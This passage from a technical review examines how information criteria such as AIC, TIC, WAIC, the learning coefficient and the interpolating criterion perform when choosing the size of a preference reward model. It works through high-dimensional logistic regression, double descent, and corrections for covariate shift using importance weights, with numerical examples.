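For 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, solving the formula numerically gives a threshold of about $\gamma=1.3$. At that signal strength, even a perfect model would predict only about 71% of labels. If preferences are more predictable than that, the 4,096-feature head from the earlier example has no maximum-likelihood estimate, and its AIC would fall towards 8,192 if training continued. The 100-feature head had an AIC of 12,300, so the largest head would now have the lowest AIC. A backbone's features are not exactly normal, but *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical distributions, which include the normal.

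Classical theory can be badly wrong even when the maximum-likelihood estimate exists. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features, a ratio that a common rule of thumb treats as safe. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average. This would turn a true score difference of 0.8 into 1.2, so a 69% preference would be estimated as 77%. The fitted weights of features with no effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, while classical theory predicts 2.66. AIC's derivation relies on the classical figure, so AIC underestimates the loss on new data.

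In the same simulations, useless features also passed a 5% significance test too often, 10.8% of the time. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) explains that the gain in fit follows a fixed multiple of the chi-squared distribution, and the 10.8% implies a multiple of about 1.5. AIC would then keep a useless feature about 24% of the time, up from 16%.

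Sur and Candès's corrections depend on only one unknown quantity, the signal strength $\gamma$, so a developer could probably use them to build a better AIC for linear heads. They stop working once the data are separable, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out. They are also unnecessary for small heads. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) shows that classical theory becomes accurate as $k/n$ goes to zero, so AIC should be fine for 100 features and 10,000 comparisons.

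### Double descent and what gets counted

Models with many more parameters than data points often predict well, though they would predict poorly if every extra parameter did as much harm as AIC's penalty implies. Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that as parameters are added, error on new data falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent.

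In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reanalysed the double descent experiments that did not involve neural networks. They argue that the second descent appears because the experimenters changed how they were adding parameters. In the decision tree experiment, the parameter count first rises because a single tree gets more leaves. A tree cannot have more leaves than data points, so the count then rises because the experimenters average over more trees. Error follows an ordinary U or L shape as leaves are added, and only falls or levels off as trees are added. Joining these two curves produces the double descent curve. When Curth and colleagues switched from leaves to trees at a different point, the peak moved or disappeared.

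Their linear regression case is closer to a reward head. With more features than data points, infinitely many choices of weights fit the data exactly, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest norm. Curth and colleagues prove that this is the same as ordinary least squares on only $n$ features, each a combination of the original ones, chosen without using the labels. Features beyond the $n$th therefore improve these combined features without increasing the number of weights fitted to the labels. A larger backbone might help a reward model similarly, by supplying better features to a head whose fitted capacity stays the same. This is only an analogy, since the study deliberately left out deep networks.

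Curth and colleagues also propose a count that reflects this. In their models, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. If $s(x)$ is the vector of weights for input $x$, the effective number of parameters on a set of $m$ inputs is

$$p=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert s(x_j)\rVert^2$$

A model that averages the 10 nearest of 10,000 training points gives each of those 10 a weight of 0.1. The squared weights sum to 0.1, and multiplying by the 10,000 training points gives an effective parameter count of 1,000. For ordinary regression with fewer features than data points, the count on the training inputs is the number of features. Once a regression fits its training data exactly, the count on those inputs stays at $n$, the number of training points, but the count on new inputs falls as features are added. Plotting test error against the count on new inputs turns the double descent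 curves back into U shapes.

The formula needs no labels for the new inputs, so a developer could compute it on unjudged prompts for a head fitted with squared loss. It measures how much noise in the training labels affects the predictions on those prompts, and it would not detect a head that had learned the wrong rule. It does not directly apply to a fully fine-tuned reward model, because that model's predictions are not weighted sums of its training labels.

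### Counting directions by their curvature

An older count, due to MacKay, uses the curvature of the log-likelihood:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $nJ$, the curvature added up over all comparisons, and $\tau$ is the strength of a prior that pulls each parameter back towards its starting value. In each direction, the fit ends up a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$ of the way from the starting value to the best-fitting value, and the effective number of parameters is the sum of these fractions. If the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 and $\tau$ is 1, the fractions are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.01, so the model has 2.41 effective parameters out of 4.

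Early stopping has a similar effect to a prior. After $T$ small steps with learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent has covered a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. This resembles the formula above with $\tau=1/(\eta T)$. When $\eta T=1$, the same four eigenvalues give 2.64 effective parameters. The count therefore reflects both the pretrained starting point and the short training that AIC ignores.

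$k_{\text{eff}}$ also cannot exceed the number of non-zero eigenvalues, so with 10,000 comparisons an AIC penalty based on it would be at most 20,000 instead of 16 billion. These eigenvalues can be computed without building the full matrix, which has 8 billion rows, because they are the same as the non-zero eigenvalues of a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of inner products between the comparisons' gradients, with each gradient scaled by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. But storing 10,000 gradients of 8 billion numbers each takes about 160 terabytes at two bytes per number. Adapters or random projections would greatly reduce the storage needed.

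The harder problem is choosing $\tau$. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 raises the count in the example from 2.41 to 3.49, and a real network may have many thousands of directions that are just as sensitive to $\tau$. The formula also relies on the hill being close to a parabola between the pretrained weights and the fine-tuned ones. Curth and colleagues add that MacKay's count cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall once there are more features than data points. The count could therefore penalise the larger of two models too heavily.

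### WAIC and sampling reward models

WAIC, Watanabe's widely applicable criterion, avoids curvature and measures how much the predictions vary. It uses the posterior, which is the distribution of parameter settings that remain plausible given a prior and the data:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p(\ell_i\mid\theta)\big]+2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\ln p(\ell_i\mid\theta)\big]$$

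Here $\ell_i$ is the label of comparison $i$, and the expectation and variance are taken over the posterior. The sum of variances is the effective number of parameters. Suppose three reward models sampled from the posterior assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to an observed label. The variance of the logarithms is about 0.0207, so 10,000 such comparisons would give about 207 effective parameters. Flat directions add nothing to the count, since moving along them changes no prediction.

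WAIC requires posterior samples, which are hard to get because each one is a complete reward model. Sampling is practical for a small linear head, but a full posterior covariance matrix for 8 billion parameters would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. WAIC is also limited in theory because it still assumes that the data are plentiful relative to the model, as Hu and Hodgkinson (2026) note in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*.

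Letting the parameters vary only within a small subspace can reduce the computation needed for sampling. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies this to reward models that score simulated robot movements, using small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The method trains the network briefly, records the path of its weights, and finds the 200 main directions of that path. After each comparison, it updates a normal distribution over the coordinates along those directions. Across 12 tasks with 60 queries each, it predicted held-out synthetic preferences as well as or better than four other Bayesian methods, including an ensemble of separately trained networks, and ran about five times faster than the ensemble.

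AIC cannot use the 200 dimensions as a parameter count. With 60 comparisons, it ranks any model with more than 41 parameters below a coin flip. The method does provide samples from which a developer could compute WAIC. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the matrix that maps 200 coordinates back to the full weights would hold 1.6 trillion numbers, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models at foundation-model scale. None of the methods they tested, including their own, predicted preferences well when the labels came from a crowd of human annotators.

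### The learning coefficient

BIC's penalty depends on how quickly the set of well-fitting parameters shrinks as the data demand a closer fit. For a regular model with $k$ parameters, the volume of settings whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best shrinks like $\varepsilon^{k/2}$, which is where the penalty $\frac{k}{2}\ln n$ comes from. Watanabe showed that for singular models the volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, replaces $k/2$ and can be much smaller. (It has nothing to do with the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ above.)

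A model with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose the score difference is $abz$, where $z$ records which response is longer, and length has no bearing on preference. The best value of $ab$ is then zero, and the excess loss is roughly proportional to $a^2b^2$. Let $a$ and $b$ each range from −1 to 1. The settings with $a^2b^2$ below 0.0001 fill 5.6% of this square, because the loss is small whenever either parameter is close enough to zero. If the loss were $a^2+b^2$, as in a regular model, only 0.008% of the square would qualify. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 divides the regular model's share by 100 but the product model's by only about 7.

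The product model has $\lambda=\frac12$, whereas a regular model with two parameters has $\lambda=1$. Watanabe's penalty for the product model is $\frac12\ln n-\ln\ln n$ nats, or about 2.4 for 10,000 comparisons, compared with 9.2 under BIC's formula (before BIC's doubling). If length did matter, the good settings would lie along a smooth curve where $ab$ is a non-zero constant, and the penalty would be $\frac12\ln n$, or 4.6 nats, the same as for one parameter. The correct penalty therefore depends on the true preferences as well as the architecture.

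A low-rank adapter is also a product, in this case of two thin matrices. If a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs no correction, only one of the two has to be zero. The coefficient for a rank-16 adapter is then about 32,700, half of the 65,536 used in BIC. For 10,000 comparisons, the penalty is still around 300,000 nats, while the total loss from predicting each comparison by coin flip is only 6,931 nats. The formula applies when there is enough data to determine the whole correction, and preference datasets are far too small for that.

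For most networks, nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the idea to reinforcement learning, uses estimates of a local version instead. The standard estimator takes the trained weights $w^*$, samples nearby weights $w$ with a noisy form of gradient descent, and measures how much the log loss $L$ rises on average:

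$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_w[L(w)]-L(w^*)\Big)$$

This only needs gradients and loss values, so it is feasible for large networks. But the theory requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum of the loss. A reward model trained for only one epoch is probably not at a minimum, and if the training pairs are separable, log loss may not have one. The sampler could then move to weights with lower loss and return a negative estimate. The sampler can also introduce its own errors. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark for checking for these errors, using networks whose exact coefficients are known.

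The local learning coefficient also appears in work on compression. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends minimum description length to singular models and proves that there is a two-part code whose excess length, for large samples, depends on this coefficient. A network with a low coefficient has many nearly equivalent parameter settings, so a sender can describe a good one with less precision.

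### A criterion for models that fit exactly

The Interpolating Information Criterion, or IIC, starts from models that fit their training data perfectly. Such models all have the same fit term, so the criterion has to rank them by something else. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, approximate the marginal likelihood of the exact fit that a regulariser or prior prefers. For linear regression with more features than data points and a preference for small weights, the result is

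$$\mathrm{IIC}=2\ln\lVert\theta^*\rVert+\frac1n\ln\det(XX^{\top})-\ln n$$

where $X$ is the matrix of features and $\theta^*$ is the smallest set of weights that fits the labels exactly. The number of features does not appear. The first term penalises models that need large weights, and the second penalises models whose outputs are sensitive to small changes in the weights. Doubling every feature halves the weights and leaves the total unchanged.

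Suppose we have two data points and $XX^{\top}$ has 2.125 on its diagonal and 1.875 elsewhere, so the model represents the points as very similar. If both labels are 1, the IIC is −1.39. If one label is 1 and the other is −1, fitting them takes weights four times as large, because the points are nearly identical, and the IIC rises to 1.39. The criterion therefore favours features that make points with similar labels look similar.

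For neural networks, the gradients of the outputs replace $X$, and another term measures the curvature of the set of exact fits. *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound on the expected squared error that rises with the IIC. Hu and Hodgkinson extend the linear formula to other penalties on the weights, including the lasso penalty, which sets many weights to zero.

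Reward models don't meet the criterion's conditions, though. It needs an exact fit, which one epoch of training on noisy preferences rarely gives. It also doesn't cover log loss on binary labels, because no finite score difference gives a label a probability of exactly 1. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues suggest using the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities, for classification. A developer would also have to know which regulariser describes how fine-tuning favours some exact fits over others, and this is an open question for neural networks.

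### Comparing a 1B and an 8B backbone

If a developer fine-tunes both backbones on the same comparisons, the fit terms are comparable because both models assign probabilities to the same labels. The penalties are harder to compare because each depends on a prior over that model's own parameters. If the squared length of the gradients is eight times as great in the larger model, for example, score differences have eight times the variance under its prior when both models use the same $\tau$. The developer could set $\tau$ separately for each model so that both priors imply the same spread of score differences on a typical comparison. WAIC would also need matched priors, as well as reliable samples from both posteriors.

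The learning coefficient omits the prior because the prior's effect becomes negligible as data accumulate. This is a poor approximation here, since much of the difference between the two backbones is in what they learned during pretraining, and 10,000 comparisons are too few to make that irrelevant.

Another option is to count the bits needed to describe what fine-tuning changed. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained a large adapter, taught a far smaller one to imitate it, and rounded the small adapter's numbers to five levels. If the change takes $C$ bits and there are $m$ training problems, the guarantee is roughly the training accuracy minus

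$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's by 9–51% and was within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's. An ordinary adapter on the same model gave no useful guarantee at any level of rounding, because it took too many bits.

The penalty depends on the size of the update, not the size of the backbone, so the guarantees for a 1B and an 8B model would be on the same scale. But Zhu and colleagues had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems with checkable answers rather than preference labels. With 10,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, keeping the penalty to ten percentage points would leave about 270 bits for the entire update, enough for around 115 numbers that each take one of five values. One model could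 also have a higher guarantee just because its update was easier to compress. The guarantee would apply only to new comparisons from the same source, because the bound assumes that the training and test problems come from the same distribution.

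## Correcting the criteria for a change of prompts

AIC estimates the log loss on new comparisons from the same source as the training data, so it estimates the wrong quantity when the prompts in use come from somewhere else. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) presents a correction for covariate shift, where the prompts change but the labelling rule stays the same. It puts more weight on comparisons whose prompts are more common in use than in training. The correction works in small statistical problems. For a reward model, the main difficulties are finding the weights and, again, counting the parameters.

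### An average over the wrong prompts

Suppose 80% of a developer's training comparisons are about coding and 20% are about medical questions, but in use the shares are reversed. Suppose also that people pick the longer response 40% of the time for coding prompts and 70% of the time for medical ones. A model with one parameter, the probability that people prefer the longer response, learns the training average, 0.46. Its log loss on new comparisons from the training source is 0.690, and AIC estimates this accurately. In use, people pick the longer response 64% of the time and the model's log loss is 0.719, which is worse than a coin flip. No complexity penalty could have predicted this, because the model has only one parameter and hasn't overfitted.

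A model with a separate parameter for each kind of prompt learns 0.40 and 0.70, which are correct for any mix of prompts. Its log loss still falls from 0.661 to 0.623 when the mix changes, because medical preferences are more predictable in this example. AIC's estimate would therefore be wrong for this model too, although the model itself needs no correction.

The same is true of any correctly specified model. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows that the true parameters give the best expected log-likelihood for every input, so they also give the best average over any mix of inputs. A misspecified model has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others, and the training mix determines the trade. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a version of this for reward models. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises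 the average divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it is compared in the data.

A change of prompts weakens one defence of AIC, that it rejects misspecified models because they fit worse. A model can fit the training prompts well and still be badly wrong about prompts that are rare in training and common in use. Kawakubo, Sugasawa and Kubokawa (2015), in *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation*, make this point about choosing variables for linear mixed models, which combine overall effects with group-specific effects. Most criteria in AIC's family assume that the candidate contains the true model. Kawakubo and colleagues argue that this assumption usually does little harm because the likelihood is a reasonable guide to prediction error, but that it is unreliable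 under covariate shift. In their simulations, a criterion that relied on the assumption had a large bias for models that left out relevant variables.

### Weighting the likelihood

Let $x$ stand for a prompt with its two responses. The weight of a comparison is the density ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

which says how much commoner $x$ is in use than in training. For any loss, the average of $r(x)$ times the loss over the training distribution equals the plain average over the distribution in use, because $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ cancels. The labels do not need weights of their own, since covariate shift leaves the labelling rule unchanged.

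In the example, the weights are $0.2/0.8=0.25$ for coding comparisons and $0.8/0.2=4$ for medical ones. Maximising the weighted log-likelihood changes the one-parameter model's estimate from 0.46 to 0.64. The model's log loss in use falls from 0.719 to 0.653, and its accuracy rises from 36% to 64%, because it now favours the longer response. The two-parameter model learns 0.40 and 0.70 with or without weights, since each parameter depends on only one kind of comparison. Its accuracy in use is 68%.

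The weighted likelihood still flatters the model, because the developer used the same comparisons to fit it. Shimodaira derived a charge for this. Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, restate the criterion in a form that lets the weights used for fitting, $w(x)$, differ from the density ratio $r(x)$. In the notation used for TIC, it is

$$\mathrm{IC}_w=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i)\ln p(\ell_i\mid x_i,\hat\theta_w)+2\operatorname{tr}\big(I_wJ_w^{-1}\big)$$

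Here $\hat\theta_w$ is the weighted fit, and $J_w$ and $I_w$ are TIC's curvature and gradient matrices, with each comparison weighted by $w$ in $J_w$ and by $r\times w$ in $I_w$. If every $r$ and $w$ is 1, the criterion is TIC. Dividing the criterion by $2n$ gives an estimate of the log loss in use, with an average error that shrinks faster than $1/n$.

### What weighting costs

With 8,000 coding and 2,000 medical comparisons, the fit now depends mostly on the 2,000. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

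$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(8{,}000\times0.25+2{,}000\times4)^2}{8{,}000\times0.25^2+2{,}000\times4^2}=\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{32{,}500}\approx3{,}077$$

The weighted fit is about as noisy as an ordinary fit to 3,077 comparisons. The charge reflects this. In a correctly specified model, the gradient and curvature matrices are equal before weighting. If coding and medical comparisons also carry the same information about every parameter, the matrices cancel and leave only the weights:

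$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I_wJ_w^{-1}\big)=k\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Fitting without weights ($w=1$) gives a charge of $k$, or 1 per parameter. Fitting with full weights ($w=r$) gives $0.8\times0.25^2+0.2\times4^2=3.25$ per parameter, which is also 10,000 divided by 3,077. (These charges are in nats, and the criterion doubles them, as AIC does.)

Weighting therefore increases the expected loss when the model is correct. For a correctly specified head with 100 features, the expected excess loss on the new prompts is half the penalty divided by $n$, which is 0.005 nats without weights and 0.016 with them. But for the one-parameter length model, which is badly misspecified, weighting reduces the loss by 0.065 nats. Shimodaira showed that with enough data, the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model, while equal weights are best for a correct one. At moderate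 sample sizes, the best weights are between the two.

A developer can get an intermediate choice by raising the density ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the example, $\lambda=0.5$ turns the weights into 0.5 and 2:

| Fitting weights | Charge per parameter, correct model | Length model's log loss in use |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ($\lambda=0$) | 1 | 0.719 |
| Flattened ($\lambda=0.5$) | 2.13 | 0.670 |
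| Full ($\lambda=1$) | 3.25 | 0.653 |

The developer can compute the criterion for several values of $\lambda$ and keep the value that gives the lowest result. To choose the size of a reward model as well, the developer would have to repeat this search for each candidate, because smaller models are more likely to be misspecified and so to need the weights. In the earlier example, going from a 13-feature head to a 100-feature one lowered $-2\ln L$ by 300, which was more than AIC's penalty of 174 for the 87 extra features. With full weights the penalty would be about 566, so the same improvement in the weighted fit would no longer justify the larger head. But if the larger head is close to correct, it doesn't need the weights, and the smaller penalty still applies.

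If different parameters matter for different prompts, the penalty varies between parameters. Suppose each feature is non-zero on only one kind of prompt. The penalty is then 0.25 for a coding feature and 4 for a medical one, whether or not the fit uses weights. The weighted improvement in fit scales by the same factor, so the decision to add any one feature is the same as under AIC, but the choice between sets of features can change. If 40 coding features would raise the log-likelihood by 120 nats and 40 medical features would raise it by 80, the net gains are 80 and 40 under AIC but 20 and 160 under the weighted criterion, so the medical features are the better addition.

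Weighting reduced error in some experiments and increased it in others. Kimura and Hino fitted a straight line to data from a parabola, with training points centred on 0 and test points centred on −5. The mean squared error was 160 without weights and 34 with full weights. It fell to 28 when they used an information criterion to choose the weights from a broader family. They also trained classifiers on five standard datasets, each split so that the density ratio was known exactly. Full weighting reduced the average error rate on three of the datasets, in one case from 33.5% to 22.1%, but raised it on the other two, from 38.3% to 41.2% and from 33.2% to 37.2%. The results varied a lot over the ten trials, so the smaller differences may be noise.

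### Rare and missing prompts

The fewer medical comparisons there are in training, the more each one has to count. If medical prompts make up 80% of use throughout, the figures for 10,000 comparisons are:

| Medical share of training | Weight of a medical comparison | Effective sample size | Charge per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3,077 | 3.25 |
| 5% | 16 | 779 | 12.8 |
| 1% | 80 | 156 | 64 |
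| 0.1% | 800 | 16 | 640 |

When 1% of the 10,000 comparisons are medical, the penalty for a 100-feature head is about 6,400 nats, close to the 6,931 nats of log loss from giving both responses equal probability in every comparison. The formula is not reliable with so few effective comparisons, but 100 medical comparisons cannot determine 100 weights well, however many coding comparisons there are.

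The method fails if the training data contain no medical comparisons. The density ratio for a medical prompt then has a denominator of zero, and there is no medical comparison to weight. Every coding comparison gets the same weight of 0.2, so weighted and unweighted fitting give the same model. The one-parameter length model learns 0.40 and picks the wrong response on 70% of medical comparisons. The two-parameter model fits the training data equally well, whatever value its medical parameter takes. AIC would select the one-parameter model because it is simpler, and nothing in the training data could show that it is wrong. Kimura and Hino's definition of covariate shift excludes this case because it requires every input that can occur in use to be possible in training.

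### A version for singular models

Shimodaira's criterion needs the inverse of a curvature matrix, so it fails for fine-tuned language models for the same reason as TIC. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, propose a Bayesian criterion, PCIC, that extends WAIC and avoids the inverse. On the same scale as the earlier formula for WAIC, the version for covariate shift is

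$$\mathrm{PCIC}=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\ln\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p(\ell_i\mid\theta)\big]+2\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{\,1+\lambda}\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\ln p(\ell_i\mid\theta)\big]$$

where $r_i$ is the density ratio for comparison $i$. The posterior here is a modified one, in which each comparison's log-likelihood counts $r_i^\lambda$ times. One factor of $r_i$ in the charge comes from measuring the loss in use, and the other $\lambda$ factors come from the influence that the comparison had on the fit. With full weights, the variance for a medical comparison counts 16 times and the variance for a coding comparison one-sixteenth of a time. If the model is regular and correct, and both kinds of comparison are equally informative, the total is again 3.25 per parameter.

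Iba and Yano prove that PCIC's average error becomes negligible in large samples for both regular and singular models. Computing PCIC takes only one set of posterior samples for each model and value of $\lambda$. In two small experiments, they fitted models to 50 noisy points from a wavy curve and tested the fits on a narrower range of inputs. When the model was a straight line, PCIC stayed close to the true test error as $\lambda$ changed, while an unweighted WAIC did not. The second experiment used a singular model, a neural network with one hidden unit and four parameters. Choosing $\lambda$ by PCIC gave an average test error close to the lowest attainable, and choosing it by WAIC gave a higher error.

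Both experiments assumed the density ratio was known. Like WAIC, PCIC needs plenty of data and compute-intensive posterior samples, so it is mainly practical for choosing between small heads on a frozen backbone.

*High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (Cao, Imori and Ing, 2025) extends weighted criteria to regressions with many features. It studies an algorithm that builds a regression model step by step, and uses a weighted criterion to decide when to stop. Deciding when to stop is similar to choosing the size of a linear head, but the method covers regression rather than binary preferences and still requires density ratios.

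### Finding the weights for text

The coding and medical example is easy because the developer only has to count two kinds of prompt. Real prompts also differ within each kind. If the medical prompts in training are exam questions but the ones in use come from worried patients, a weight of 4 gives the exam questions more influence without making the model better suited to the patients. Finer categories would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer comparisons and some would be empty.

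Using the full text instead of categories requires a density ratio for each prompt. One approach is to estimate the two densities separately and divide, but *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns that this tends to perform poorly because estimating a density is hard. With text, small errors can accumulate across tokens. For example, a developer could train one language model on the training prompts and another on the prompts in use, then compare the probabilities they give to a 200-token prompt. If the difference in log-probability is off by 0.02 nats per token, always in the same direction, the ratio is wrong by a factor of $e^4\approx55$.

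Estimating the ratio directly is usually better. A simple way is to train a classifier to distinguish training prompts from prompts seen in use, with equal numbers of each. If it gives a prompt a probability $c$ of coming from use, the estimated ratio is $c/(1-c)$. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while 0.999 gives 999, so small errors near 1 have large effects. If the classifier can separate the two sources perfectly, the weights are useless. A classifier that sees whole prompts may come close to perfect separation, since it can use differences in formatting or length that have nothing to do with preferences.

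Kimura and Hino (2024) describe several other direct estimators in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* and say that accuracy deteriorates significantly when the two distributions are far apart. One remedy is to create intermediate datasets and multiply the ratios between neighbours, so that a ratio of 10,000 becomes the product of four ratios of 10. Another is to estimate the ratio in a feature space where the distributions are closer together. For a linear reward head, the backbone's representation seems a natural choice. But prompts that look alike in that space could still have different preference labels, in which case the shift would not be a pure covariate shift in the features.

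Choosing between good models also requires very accurate weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) proposes a criterion for combining models instead of choosing one. To prove that it works, the paper assumes that the density ratio is bounded and that the error in estimating it is negligible compared with the smallest excess prediction error available. Two reward models of different sizes may differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy on new prompts, so a modest error in the weights could easily reverse their ranking.

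Changes in the responses may be easier to correct for than changes in the prompts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies Shimodaira's weighting to language-model reward models as the assistant changes during training. The original and updated assistants are both language models, so each assigns a probability to any response, and dividing these probabilities gives the ratio the weighting needs. Users' prompts don't come from language models with known probabilities, so the ratio for prompts can't be calculated this way.

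It is also unclear how much weighting would help a large reward model, even with perfect weights. A model that can order every training pair correctly can drive the weighted loss towards zero under any positive weights, so the weights affect the result mainly through the path that training takes. Kimura and Hino (2023) say that Shimodaira's criterion does not work for complicated nonparametric models, and use weighted validation data instead. However, their survey also cites 2023 work by Gogolashvili and colleagues showing that weighting can still matter for nonparametric models if they are misspecified.

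### A test on corrupted images

Nakai and colleagues tested whether an unweighted criterion can rank image classifiers correctly on new inputs, which matters to a developer who has no density ratios. They trained many versions of three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They varied settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay within each architecture, and also varied depth and width for one of them. They then tested the classifiers on images with added corruptions or perturbations, which change the input but should not change the correct class.

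Before testing on the altered images, Nakai and colleagues computed six families of measures from the original data, including information criteria, calibration, and sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. For each of 26 sets of trained networks, they used a measure to pick one network and compared it with the best and worst in the set using normalised regret, which is 0 if the pick is the best network and 1 if it is the worst.

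| Basis for the choice | Mean normalised regret |
|---|---|
| Best single sharpness measure | 0.132 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 |
| Accuracy on unaltered validation images | 0.178 |
| Optimisation measures, family average | 0.221 |
| Calibration measures, family average | 0.223 |
| Information criteria, family average | 0.242 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |
| Loss on unaltered validation images | 0.435 |

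Information criteria did better than random choice. It is unfair to compare their 0.242 with the best sharpness measure's 0.132, because 0.242 is an average over the whole family, and some criteria may have done much better than others, while 0.132 is the result for the best of many individual measures. The optimisation and calibration families offer the closest like-for-like comparisons, and their averages were similar. Accuracy on ordinary validation images also did better than the average information criterion, and it is much easier to compute.

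The "best" network in this benchmark is the one with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images. A network that scores 60% in training and 55% on altered images therefore ranks above one that scores 99% and 80%, although the second is far more useful. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that they excluded networks with a training loss above 0.01, a threshold they had not planned in advance. Some comparisons between families changed when they removed the threshold.

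The filter also makes the result a poor test of AIC's parameter penalty. The networks trained on 40,000 images, so a loss of 0.01 or less means that $-2\ln L$ is at most 800. Under the usual formula, a network with 400 more parameters than another could not have the lower AIC. Where depth and width varied, the smallest network would therefore almost always have the lowest AIC. For the other two architectures, all the networks in a set should have the same number of parameters, so their AIC ranking would depend only on training loss.

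Many measures did no better than chance at ranking two networks of the same architecture that differed only in learning rate. Several families of measures, including information criteria, made fewer errors when the networks differed in weight decay. Nakai and colleagues caution that these results don't establish how the measures would rank transformers or behave under more natural shifts. Changing the prompts for a reward model involves both a transformer and a more natural shift.

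### How comparisons connect to new prompts

Pukdee and colleagues take an approach that does not need density ratios. They show that a reward model's accuracy on a test distribution depends on two properties they call margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the difference between the true scores of its two responses. The model orders the pair correctly if its error in estimating this difference is smaller than the margin.

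Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons limit errors on the test distribution. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of score functions that a reward model can express, and write $\Delta f$ for the difference between the scores that a function $f$ gives to two responses. The connectivity is

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{H}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y}\big[f(x,y)-g(x,y)\big]}$$

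where the denominator uses test prompts and responses. If two functions nearly agree on every training comparison but disagree on test responses, the training data cannot tell which is right, and the connectivity is low. For a linear head, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. Pukdee and colleagues bound the expected squared error in the score differences by a complexity term divided by $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$. The complexity term shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the model. This bound assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the true score function.

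In the earlier example of coding and medical prompts, a score might depend only on response length. If lengths vary equally for both kinds of prompt, a head with one length weight for all prompts has a connectivity of 2, because the difference between two independent lengths has twice the variance of one length. A head with separate weights has a connectivity of 0.5, since two versions that differ only in their medical weight disagree on 20% of training comparisons but on 80% of prompts in use. If training contains no medical comparisons, the second head has a connectivity of zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

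More generally, adding functions to $\mathcal{H}$ can never raise the connectivity, because the formula takes the lowest ratio over all pairs of functions. A larger reward head that contains the smaller one therefore has the same or lower connectivity and a larger complexity term. However, the larger head is also more likely to contain the true score function. In the length example, the head with one weight had the higher connectivity but gave the wrong answers. The argument does not directly apply to a change of backbone, since the larger model's functions need not include the smaller model's.

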